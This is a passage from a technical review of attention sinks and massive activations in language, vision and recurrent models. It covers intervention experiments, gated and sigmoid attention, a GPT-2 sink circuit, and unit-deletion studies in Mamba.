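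To find out what these numbers do, Sun and colleagues set them either to zero or to their average over 100 other texts. They made this change once, at the layer where the numbers first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

| Model | Measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Average accuracy on five tests | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
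| LLaMA2-13B | Perplexity on WikiText | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Average accuracy on five tests | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

A control experiment set equally many activations of median size to zero, which did no harm. This control is weak because changing 0.2 to zero is a far smaller disturbance than changing 2,500 to zero. The comparison with the mean is more informative, because it shows that the model needs the very large activations to be large but makes almost no use of how they vary between texts.

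The mean is not even an exact match. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so the replacement is typically off by hundreds of times the size of an ordinary activation. The model tolerates this because each layer normalises a token's vector before reading it:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}}$$

Suppose a vector with 4,096 coordinates has entries of 2,557 and −1,507, and the rest are about 0.2 in magnitude. After normalisation, the two large entries are 55.1 and −32.5, and the rest are about 0.004 in magnitude. Adding 141 to the first entry before normalisation changes the normalised pair only to 55.9 and −31.2. Setting both large entries to zero before normalisation raises the others to about 1 in magnitude, as in an ordinary token, so the later layers can no longer distinguish the sink.

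Zeroing massive activations and evicting the first tokens damage LLaMA2-13B to a similar extent. On books from the same collection, perplexity reaches 4,759 with zeroing and 5,158 with eviction. Both probably break the model in the same way, though similar scores from two badly broken models are not strong evidence for this.

The location of massive activations may also explain why eviction hurts some models more than others. In MPT models, these activations occur only at the first token, and in LLaMA2-7B only at the first token and the first strong delimiter, so a moving window soon loses them all. Falcon-40B also has them on other delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of". If Falcon-7B is similar, its window often still contains a sink after the first tokens are evicted.

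Zeroing massive activations doesn't isolate the effect of the attention sink, because they seem to have a second function. The 2026 study by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, subtitled *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, finds that these activations give the token a nearly constant vector across layers, which acts like a built-in parameter of the whole model. Attention sinks act within individual heads. The two usually occur together because modern transformers normalise vectors before each layer, and changing that design separates them. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, also from 2026, likewise questions whether massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that the two jointly limit how much tokens mix. Some of the collapse in LLaMA2 may therefore come from losing the constant vector rather than the sink.

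*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) covers a wider range of models and reports that suppressing massive activations does not always make perplexity explode. A safe way to suppress them would be useful because in Gemma-3 they can exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and turn into infinities during training or use.

### Zeroing the sink's value

A gentler intervention keeps the sink's key, so the sink still absorbs attention, but sets its value to zero, so heads receive nothing from it. If attending to the sink serves only to switch a head off, this should change almost nothing.

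In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues zeroed the first token's value in two Qwen3 models, either in every head or only in heads with a sink score above 0.75. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a short passage) and GSM8K (mathematics problems), along with the average over nine tests.

| Model | Heads with the value zeroed | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average |
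|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75.4 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Sink score above 0.75 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 50.3 | 61.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 79.1 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Sink score above 0.75 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 74.7 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 65.9 |

The first token's value is dispensable in the strong sink heads. But zeroing it in all heads halved the smaller model's lead over guessing on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing it in all heads negligible, which isn't true of this model, Qwen3-8B.

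The damage must involve the heads that score 0.75 or less, many of which would count as sink heads under Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3. In some of them, the first token apparently contributes something that later layers use. This could be a constant, as with massive activations, or information about the prompt. Replacing the value with its mean would distinguish the two, but Fu and colleagues tried only zero.

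The pattern across tests is also odd because it reverses what Sok and colleagues found when they deleted sink heads from Qwen3-4B. In their experiment, multiple-choice scores held up and GSM8K collapsed, whereas here GSM8K was unchanged and MMLU fell. The models and interventions differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a sink shouldn't be judged by one kind of test.

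### No-op sinks and broadcast sinks

The Qwen3 results would make sense if some heads use a sink to do nothing and others use it to add something. Fesser and colleagues call these no-op sinks and broadcast sinks. If token $i$ attends with weight $A_{is}$ to a broadcast sink whose value is $v_s$, the token's update is about $A_{is}v_s$. The updates of all the tokens are then multiples of $v_s$, so together they form a rank-one matrix.

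An attention map shows only the weights, so it can't distinguish a no-op sink from a broadcasting one, but the bound that Fesser and colleagues prove on the value of a no-op sink can. Broadcasting also differs from the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues describe, because the differences between tokens don't change if every token receives exactly the same vector.

Fesser and colleagues first tested the distinction on two small models trained on artificial tasks with sequences of 32 random vectors. In the no-op task, an attention head has to leave some tokens unchanged and erase the others. The trained head gave 99.3% of its attention to a dedicated first token when it had to leave a token unchanged, and 1.2% when it had to erase one. The first token's value had a norm of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens. A norm of 0.063 is about the largest the bound allows, since the 0.7%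 of attention on other tokens could by itself produce an output of about 0.06.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must pick out one token in each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position, so the content it must send differs each time. Both layers formed strong sinks on the chosen token. Fesser and colleagues then changed the sink in each model and measured the mean squared error on the task.

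| Change to the sink | No-op task | Broadcast task, first layer | Broadcast task, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Sink value from another sequence | 0.019 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| Ordinary value from another sequence | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.01 |
| Sink removed and other weights rescaled | 0.14 | 0.59 | 2.27 |

For the no-op sink, only the last two changes do harm. The head needs a position to attend to that has a value near zero. If the value there is an ordinary one, the head adds it to every token that was supposed to receive nothing.

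The two layers of the broadcast model behave differently. In the first layer, zeroing the sink's value is disastrous, but a sink value from another sequence works almost as well as the original. In the second layer, a sink value from another sequence is nearly as bad as an ordinary value. It moves the model's output towards the correct answer for the other sequence rather than simply breaking the model. Measured against that answer, the error falls from 1.91 to 0.23. The second-layer sink carries the message itself, so only a value with the right message can replace it.

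Fesser and colleagues then studied pretrained models, though these were vision transformers, not language models. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, usually adding a CLS token that summarises the image. In the models they examined, CLS is the main sink in early layers, and image patches are the main sinks in deeper ones. In the largest DINOv2 model, sinks in early and middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, while sinks in deeper layers have value vectors of ordinary length and produce updates close to rank one.

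The team tested what these sinks do by changing their values or the attention they received, then measuring how far the final patch representations moved. Zeroing a no-op sink's value changed the representations little, as did replacing it with the head's average sink value or a sink value from another image. Substituting an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink changed them much more. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value changed the representations substantially. Substituting the average sink value or one from another image changed them much less than substituting an ordinary value, so most of what these sinks broadcast is the same for every image, unlike the message in the artificial task.

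This may not carry over to language models in detail. Tokens in a vision transformer can attend to the whole image, so a sink on a patch could collect information from all of it, whereas the first token of a text can't attend to anything after it. The study also measured changes in internal representations, which may not affect what a model can do with an image.

### Replacing the sink in a recurrent state

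The rank-one state sink allows a similar test in a recurrent layer. In all 36 recurrent layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Ma and colleagues split each head's state into a sink, which lies along the head's average value, and the remaining content. They did this one token before the end of 3,584-token prompts. They altered the state once, let the model continue with its normal updates, and measured the loss on the next 512 tokens.

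| State after the change | Extra loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Content only, sink removed | 0.073 |
| Sink only, content removed | 0.067 |
| Sink replaced by its mean over other prompts | 0.002 |
| Sink replaced by one from a prompt of random tokens | 0.017 |

Replacing the sink with its average avoids about 97% of the damage from removing it. Replacing it with a sink from meaningless text still avoids about three quarters. Removing the content does nearly as much harm as removing the sink, although in the median head the content holds only a quarter of the energy.

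The head's normalisation explains why removal and replacement differ so much. When the sink's part of a reading, $b$, is much longer than the content's part, $r$, the rescaled reading is approximately

$$\sqrt{d_v}\left(\pm\frac{\bar{v}}{\|\bar{v}\|} + \frac{r}{\|b\|}\right)$$

where $d_v$ is the dimension of the value vectors and $\bar{v}$ is the head's average value. The first term is a bias, because it always lies along the same line. The second is the content, with $1/\|b\|$ as its gain.

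In the median head, the sink part is 2.3 times as large as the content part, so a reading rescaled to length 1 has a sink part of 0.92 and a content part of 0.40. Removing the sink removes the bias and raises the content part to 1, which is 2.5 times its usual strength. Replacing the sink with a slightly weaker one, so that the ratio is 2.0, gives a sink part of 0.89 and a content part of 0.45. The bias hardly changes, and the content is only 12% too strong.

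Evicting the first token from an attention layer's memory also makes the remaining tokens' contribution too large. But one can remove the sink's value from an attention head and keep its term in the softmax denominator, as in the Qwen3 experiment. In a Gated DeltaNet head, the same vector provides both the bias and the gain, so removing it from the state removes both. Removing only the bias, after the normalisation, would leave the gain unchanged and show which of the two the model needs.

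The 0.073-nat increase in loss probably understates how much the model relies on the sink. The median head's memory lasts about 17 tokens, and each new value contains some of the average value, so the sink starts to rebuild immediately. The loss is averaged over 512 tokens, most of which come after the sink has largely recovered in a typical head. In a related test, Ma and colleagues removed the content after every token instead of once, and the increase in loss grew from 0.067 to 1.66 nats. They don't report results for repeatedly removing the sink or repeatedly replacing it with its mean.

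These tests also cover only one of the five hybrids that Ma and colleagues studied, so they don't show that the sink can be replaced with little loss in the other four, or that the gate-based sink in pure Mamba models can be.

### How far the pattern holds

In several of these experiments, removing the sink harms performance, but replacing it with something that carries no information about the current input works nearly as well as keeping it. This is true of the first tokens of Llama-2-13B, the massive activations of both LLaMA2 models, the broadcast sinks in vision transformers, and the state sink in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

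For a language model that always starts with BOS, part of this follows from the architecture. BOS can attend only to itself, so its keys and values are identical in every text, and swapping in the BOS value from another text would change nothing. The experiments are informative because they mostly deal with sinks that could have varied from one input to another. The first word of a text can be different each time, the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B comes after other words, an image patch can attend to the whole image, and a recurrent state depends on everything before it.

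A constant sink can still take part in a computation that depends on the text. In an attention head, how much each token attends to the sink determines when the head is active, and none of the replacements fixed that amount. If a head attends 95% to the sink at commas and 10% at verbs, forcing the average on every token would make the head too active at commas and not active enough at verbs, even though the sink's value stays the same. How much the state sink contributes to a reading similarly depends on the current token's query, so its contribution can still vary between tokens after Ma and colleagues have replaced the stored sink with an average.

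Some sinks carry content that matters. The clearest case is the second layer of the artificial broadcast model, where the training task required it. In language models, Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation can act as a local sink while also gathering information from the words before it, so punctuation sinks aren't always empty. The first token's value in the weaker sink heads of Qwen3-8B could be another case, but zeroing alone can't establish that. The state sink is a mild exception too, because substituting one from random tokens does more harm than substituting one from ordinary prompts. It seems to depend somewhat on the kind of input, though not on the particular text.

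In some other models, the sink's presence matters less than the Llama results suggest. Falcon-7B gets only 0.39 nats worse when its first tokens are removed, and diffusion language models get only slightly worse when their sinks are masked. A no-op sink's value can be removed, but the model still needs somewhere to send the attention.

The same test would be useful for whole heads, such as the Pythia sink heads that Jiang and Zhang zeroed. If those heads mainly add a constant vector, replacing their outputs with averages over other texts should avoid most of the damage that zeroing caused. If the damage remained, the heads' contribution would have to depend on the text.

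## Training experiments: models built to do without sinks

The experiments so far altered models that had already learned to use a sink. Training new models with a different kind of attention tests whether they have to learn one at all, and often they don't. With some changes to attention, the share going to the first token falls to a few per cent, and the model predicts text at least as well as a model with standard attention. But the new models still suppress much of what their heads produce, and in some cases sinks reappear in another form.

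### A gate on each head's output

A head with a sink reduces its output indirectly, by moving attention to a token with almost no value. A gate reduces the output directly. In the simplest version, each head has one extra weight vector $w$, and the layer multiplies the head's output by a number between zero and one:

$$o'_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t)\, o_t, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's vector. If $w \cdot x_t$ is −4 at a comma, the gate is 0.018 and the head contributes almost nothing, regardless of where it attends. If $w \cdot x_t$ is 3 at a verb, the gate lets 95% of the output through. The attention weights still sum to one, but the head no longer has to put surplus attention on a harmless token. A finer-grained version has a separate gate for each coordinate of the head's output.

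Qiu and colleagues compared many such gates in 2025. In their main series, they trained 15-billion-parameter models, which use about 2.5 billion parameters per token, from scratch on 400 billion tokens each. The largest activation in the table is an average over layers.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
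| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Unable to fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

This pattern fits the no-op account well. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 can at most halve a head's output, and the model with that gate kept nearly all of its sink. A gate on a token's value vector changes what every later token receives from that token, so the gate can't switch the head off for a comma and on for a verb. A gate shared across heads turns them all down together. The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate that depended on the current token and could approach zero.

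The best gate also lowered the loss by 0.045 nats. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.8% on MMLU and from 52.9% to 55.3% on GSM8K. Using the same number of extra parameters for 16 more heads per layer lowered the loss by only 0.012 nats, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain.

Losing the sink doesn't explain most of the gain either. The shared gate lowered the loss by 0.038 nats, even though that model still put 30% of its attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity. A head's value and output matrices normally act together as a single low-rank matrix, and putting a gate between them makes the head more expressive. So better scores from a gated model are not good evidence that the sink was harmful.

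The gain was smaller in a longer training run. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered the loss by 0.008 nats. The gate also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model failed to train without the gate but trained normally with it.

Gating helped most when Qiu and colleagues stretched the context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the model's position codes, without further training. On RULER, a test of long-context retrieval and reasoning, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the baseline scored 31.7. Before the stretching, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the baseline's sinks could not adjust to the new position codes. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

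### What took over from the sink

The gated models in these experiments kept all their heads, and each head gained a new way to reduce its own output. No head took over from another, although Jiang and Zhang claim that sink heads are replaceable and cite Qiu and colleagues as support.

The gate seems to keep the heads' outputs small, much as the sink does. In the gated model, the numbers in those outputs had an average size of 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, about the same as in the ungated baseline, which relies on the sink instead. Removing the gates from the trained model would make its heads add far too much to the residual stream, as Llama-2's heads do after the first tokens leave its memory.

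Sun and colleagues at New York University repeated the comparison with 7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each. In their baseline, 46.0% of heads had a sink by Gu and colleagues' measure. Adding one gate per head reduced this to 6.4%, and adding one gate per coordinate reduced it to 4.5%. Perplexity hardly changed, from 10.1 in the baseline to 10.0 or 10.1 with gates. The quality gain in the earlier study may therefore depend on the training recipe.

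They also varied the information available to the gate. 41.1% of heads still had a sink when the gate depended only on the token's position, and 31.1% did when it depended only on which word or word piece the token was. Whether a head is needed at a comma, for example, apparently can't be determined from the comma alone, because it also depends on the preceding text.

### Attention that need not sum to one

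Another approach is to change softmax itself. In sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score:

$$o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

Without normalisation, a head's attention weights can all be close to zero at once, so a head with nothing to copy can produce almost no output. Gu and colleagues found that models of up to one billion parameters trained this way did not form sinks.

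The drawback of sigmoid attention is that it doesn't limit the total weight. Early in training, most scores are near zero, so most weights are near 0.5. With 1,000 tokens in view, the output is then about 500 times the plain average of the values, which is roughly what softmax would give. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) links the instability of sigmoid attention to these large early outputs.

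OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models keep softmax but add a learned number $s$ for each head to the denominator. If $z_{t,j}$ is the score of token $j$, the weights are

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{e^{z_{t,j}}}{e^{s} + \sum_{m} e^{z_{t,m}}}$$

The term $e^s$ takes a share of the attention but has no value vector, so that share adds nothing to the output. Write $Z_t$ for the sum over the real tokens. The head's output is then the ordinary softmax output multiplied by

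$$\frac{Z_t}{Z_t + e^{s}} = \sigma(\ln Z_t - s)$$

This is a sigmoid gate controlled by the attention scores. Suppose $s$ is 5. If no token matches the query well and $\ln Z_t$ is 2, the gate is 0.05. If one token has a score of 9, the gate opens to 0.98.

Qiu and colleagues report that in gpt-oss, real tokens no longer act as attention sinks or carry massive activations. But the learned term doesn't always absorb all the surplus attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention even though the model has such a term. The MiniMax team had the same problem in several heads before it dropped its own version of the term.

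### Idle heads remain

The same paper directly compares ordinary attention, a learned sink term and gates. Fu and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with 20 training tokens per parameter. They trained a second version of each model with a penalty on uneven use of the heads. The penalty is based on the average fraction of its output that each head lets through, which in an ordinary model is one minus the head's attention to the sink. It grows with the spread of these averages within a layer. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

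| Attention | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8152 | 0.7591 | 0.7243 |
| Learned sink term | 0.8123 | 0.7583 | 0.7226 |
| Gated | 0.8176 | 0.7572 | 0.7232 |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 0.8123 | 0.7562 | 0.7198 |
| Learned sink term, with penalty | 0.8116 | 0.7567 | 0.7202 |
| Gated, with penalty | 0.8121 | 0.7547 | 0.7197 |

The differences between kinds of attention are very small, and in the smallest model gating is slightly worse than ordinary attention. The penalty usually makes a larger difference. It improves every model, and at 2 billion parameters the three kinds of attention perform almost equally well with it. At every size, an ordinary model with the penalty does better than a gated model without it, even though the penalty only encourages heads to rest about equally often and still allows sinks.

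Schallon argues that sink heads are wasted capacity, and retraining a finished model couldn't settle whether that is true. In these experiments, using the heads more evenly from the start of training lowered the loss of ordinary models by 0.4–0.6%, which suggests that some capacity is wasted, though not much.

Models designed to do without sinks still have idle heads that are candidates for deletion. Fu and colleagues found many heads with little activity in gpt-oss-20b, which has a learned sink term, and in Qwen3-Next, which has gates. Gated models developed uneven head use faster than ordinary ones, perhaps because a gate works from the first training step, whereas an ordinary model first has to learn to ignore the first token's value.

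### Which ingredients produce a sink

Sun and colleagues also changed other parts of their 7-billion-parameter model, one at a time, and trained it again.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention layers instead of feed-forward layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
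| No penalty on large weights | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 instead of 32 of dimension 128 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

(DynamicTanh squashes each number in a token's vector separately, whereas normalisation divides the whole vector by its size.)

The second and third rows show that sinks don't need massive activations. With DynamicTanh, the largest activation fell by 96%, yet more heads had sinks. The model still distinguished the first token from the others, but Sun and colleagues did not identify how. The small effect of the weight penalty fits Súkeník and colleagues' argument that such penalties favour sinks, but a third of the heads formed sinks without the penalty.

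Head dimension has a much larger effect on sinks. The sink's key has to be distinct from all other keys for almost any query, and Sun and colleagues argue that a head needs enough dimensions to keep them separate. Smaller heads reduced sinks but also made the model worse.

Changing the range of positions that count towards the loss removed most sinks without increasing perplexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words, which is most useful when the model has to predict from short contexts. But the very large activations in that model suggest that some sinks may have moved to other early tokens, whose own predictions no longer counted towards the loss. Sun and colleagues would have missed these sinks if they counted only those on the first token, as Gu and colleagues do in their figures.

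Sun and colleagues' results also differ from those of Barbero and colleagues, who found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token contexts. When Sun and colleagues limited contexts to 256 tokens, 42.1% of heads still had a sink, so a short context alone doesn't prevent sinks. Sun and colleagues' models were about 60 times larger and were trained on 20 times as much text.

### A sink circuit in GPT-2

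The way a finished model produces its sink can be very specific. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced it in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In this model, a query is the sum of a part computed from the token and a learned constant $b_Q$, the query bias. The bias adds a term to every attention score that depends only on the token receiving the attention:

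$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

where $W_K$ is the key matrix. If this term is 7 higher for the first token than for the others, it multiplies that token's unnormalised weight by about 1,100, whichever token is looking.

The term is large for the first token because of its position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. The first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with three very large coordinates, and in most later layers the key matrix maps those coordinates onto the direction of the query bias.

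Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of each sample directed 56.3% of their attention to the first position.

| Intervention | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 1.7% |
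| Skip all feed-forward layers | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |
| Zero the first token's own vector, but keep its position | 56.1% |

The sink depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on its identity. Swapping the processed position signals of the first two tokens after the first feed-forward layer reduced attention to the first position to 3.5%. Swapping their raw position vectors at the same point left it at 55.7%.

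Each part of this circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to earlier studies that found sinks in models without query biases, without position encodings or without feed-forward layers. The attention-only model of Sun and colleagues also has sinks without feed-forward layers. Sinks must therefore form from different parts in different architectures.

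If one component is removed from a design, the model may still form a sink from the others during training, as the DynamicTanh model did, whereas a gate removes much of the need for one. The GPT-2 experiments measured attention, not prediction loss, so they show what produces the sink in GPT-2 but not how much worse its predictions would be without it.

### Is rescaling essential?

Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks belong to a wider pattern, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. An attention sink enlarges the softmax denominator and so shrinks the contribution of every other token. They describe a similar effect in the normalisation layers. In many models, a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream, which they call residual sinks, are unusually large for nearly every token. Massive activations, by contrast, occur at only a few tokens.

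A large coordinate increases the number by which normalisation divides the whole vector. The layer then multiplies the coordinate by a learned weight close to zero, 0.004 in one of their models, compared with about 1 for most others. The coordinate shrinks the rest of the vector while contributing little itself, much like a sink token with a small value. If it accounts for a fraction $r$ of the vector's length and no other learned weight exceeds 1, the typical size of the numbers after normalisation is at most about

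$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

With $r = 0.95$, this is 0.31.

Researchers tested whether models need this mechanism by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. The baseline reached a loss of 1.964 nats, with a largest activation of about 6,000. Training failed to converge when they capped activations at 100 or less, but with a cap of 1,000 it finished at a loss of 1.970. With gated attention, the model trained even with a cap of 10, which raised the loss by only 0.003 nats. The instability therefore seems to come mainly from attention heads that have lost their sink and have no other way to reduce their output.

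In the model with gated attention, adding a second gate after each normalisation layer reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951 nats. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which calls outlier-driven rescaling "essential". Models seem to need some way to rescale their internal signals, but a gate can do this at least as well as an outlier. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why rescaling is necessary.

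Qiu and colleagues' evidence from removing normalisation is harder to interpret. Their DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at the lowest learning rate they tried, and its loss of 2.216 was about 0.25 nats worse than the baseline. Sun and colleagues found no such increase in loss. The learning rate may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues trained both their baseline and their DynamicTanh model at 0.0003, while Qiu and colleagues compared a baseline at 0.0043 with a DynamicTanh model at 0.0005. DynamicTanh may work well enough at low rates but prevent a model from benefiting from high ones.

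### Sinks that change form

Fesser and colleagues found a clearer case of relocation in vision transformers. They trained a large model for 50 epochs with and without gates, and counted no-op sinks and broadcast sinks separately.

| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Gates and a global pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

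Gating eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the total number of sinks about elevenfold. With gates, heads no longer needed a sink to do nothing, but they still needed one to send the same information to every part of the image. It is less clear why gating made these broadcast sinks so much more common.

The global pathway was meant to supply that missing route by pooling information from the whole image and adding it to every token without passing it through any one position. In a small artificial task, the model at first did not use the pathway and still sent up to 91% of its attention to one token. The broadcast moved to the pathway only when Fesser and colleagues penalised attention for carrying the shared signal. In the large model, using the pathway and penalty without gates reduced broadcast sinks to 0.04 per image, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 54.9%.

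Registers, which are extra tokens that carry no part of the image, also change where sinks form. Developers add them to receive surplus attention. In a DINOv2 model with registers, most of the sinks moved to the registers, including some of the broadcast sinks.

It isn't clear whether gated language models also develop more broadcast sinks. The fall from 46.7% to 4.8% in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues concerns only the first token, so it doesn't rule out sinks later in the text. Their attention maps offer slight evidence of such sinks, because the gated model's final layer concentrated more on individual tokens within the text than the baseline's did. Those tokens may simply be relevant, and measuring their value vectors would help to determine whether they are sinks.

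### Hybrids with gated attention

Qwen3-Next, like some other recent models, combines gated attention with recurrent layers. Qiu and colleagues found that its attention sinks were weaker than those in the other models they examined, and that its largest activation was only 38.5. But one coordinate was consistently larger than the rest across tokens, so the model still had a residual sink.

Their 2-billion-parameter series includes hybrids with three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

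| Model | Largest activation | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Attention only, gated | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Hybrid | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| Hybrid, gated | 1,100 | 1.921 |
| Recurrent only | 510 | 1.933 |

The recurrent-only model has no softmax attention, so it can't form an ordinary attention sink, yet it predicted text better than the attention-only models. This weakens any claim that training needs attention sinks. The model may still depend on rescaling, though, because its recurrent layers have their own gates.

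Rizwan and colleagues tested the combination in much smaller models, with about one million parameters. Gating did not have its published effect, but this is weak evidence about large models, since Sun and colleagues did reproduce the effect at 7 billion parameters. Changing the training objective without changing the architecture removed almost all of the sink, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks depend on which predictions the model has to make.

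Removing attention sinks from a hybrid model wouldn't necessarily affect its state sinks, because a gate on an attention head doesn't change how a recurrent layer writes to its memory. Preventing state sinks would probably require changing the recurrent layer.

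## Deletion experiments in Mamba: what the state-sink units carry

For recurrent models, the main evidence comes from deleting units in trained models. Jiang and Zhang silenced the units whose gates rise at BOS, compared the damage with that from silencing the same number of other units, and then repeated the procedure on four transformers. An earlier version of their paper, *Detection vs. Execution* (Jiang, 2026), reports most of the same experiments. Silencing these units clearly harms a Mamba model, but it is less clear that the model needs the state sink itself.

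### The design of the experiments

Each Mamba unit has two gates. The timestep $\Delta$, which defines the gate-based state sink, controls how much the unit writes and forgets. A separate output gate then scales what the unit reads from its state, $y_t$:

$$o_t = \text{SiLU}(z_t)\, y_t, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The layer computes $z_t$ separately from the timestep, as *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes for Mamba-2, so an experimenter can change one gate without changing the other.

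Jiang and Zhang planned 12,096 experiments, covering every combination of four models, six interventions, seven sets of units, six choices of layers, four tasks and three random seeds. The models were Mamba-1 with 130 million and 2.8 billion parameters and Mamba-2 with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. Three interventions set the output gate to zero, one or its average, two set the timestep to zero or its median, and one set the input to the recurrence to zero. Jiang and Zhang ran 6,060 of the experiments and postponed two tasks that use artificial languages.

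Each result comes from 30 documents of up to 512 tokens. The documents are Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2, and the paper repeats the main experiments on Pile-10k, a mixture of web text, books and code. The main score is the average loss on the first eight tokens after BOS, which is an average over about 240 predictions. The paper describes a second score in two different ways, as the loss on predicting a newline and as the loss on the eight tokens after a newline.

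The size-matched random sets contain only units that are not BOS-specialists, and the main Mamba-2 results use 30 such sets. The confidence intervals reflect how much the random sets differ from one another, not how much the result would change with other documents. The gap between the results on the two collections of text is a better guide to that.

Jiang and Zhang registered the grid and the 0.5 threshold for specialists before running the experiments, and amended the plan several times. They added the retrieval test and the transformer comparison as registered extensions in May 2026. They added at least one check to the later version in response to a reviewer's objection to an earlier version, so it can't have been in the original plan. They did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 6,060 experiments, this would be a serious problem for a surprising result picked out afterwards,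 but it matters less for the main results, which they chose in advance and repeated on a second collection.

### Damage to predictions after BOS

The table gives the extra loss, in nats beyond the random controls, from changing the output gates of all BOS-specialists in every layer.

| Model | Silenced, WikiText-2 | Silenced, Pile-10k | Output gate set to one, WikiText-2 | Output gate set to one, Pile-10k |
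|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 3.76 | 3.76 | 26.62 | 31.53 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 2.13 | 1.64 | 19.94 | 19.88 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 1.84 | 2.26 | 2.48 | 2.48 |

Every effect is positive. In the smallest model, the loss rises by 3.76 nats, which divides the probability of the right token by about 43. On these tokens, the specialists meet the definition of "necessary".

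The deleted specialists make up 29% of all channels in the largest Mamba-1, or roughly 96,000, but only 254 of 5,120 heads, about 5%, in the largest Mamba-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Silencing them has about as large an effect in both models. The earlier version of the paper describes the Mamba-2 effects as two to three times smaller than those in the largest Mamba-1, but that isn't true of the 2.7-billion-parameter model when the heads are silenced. Relative to the share of the layer removed, its specialists matter considerably more than Mamba-1's.

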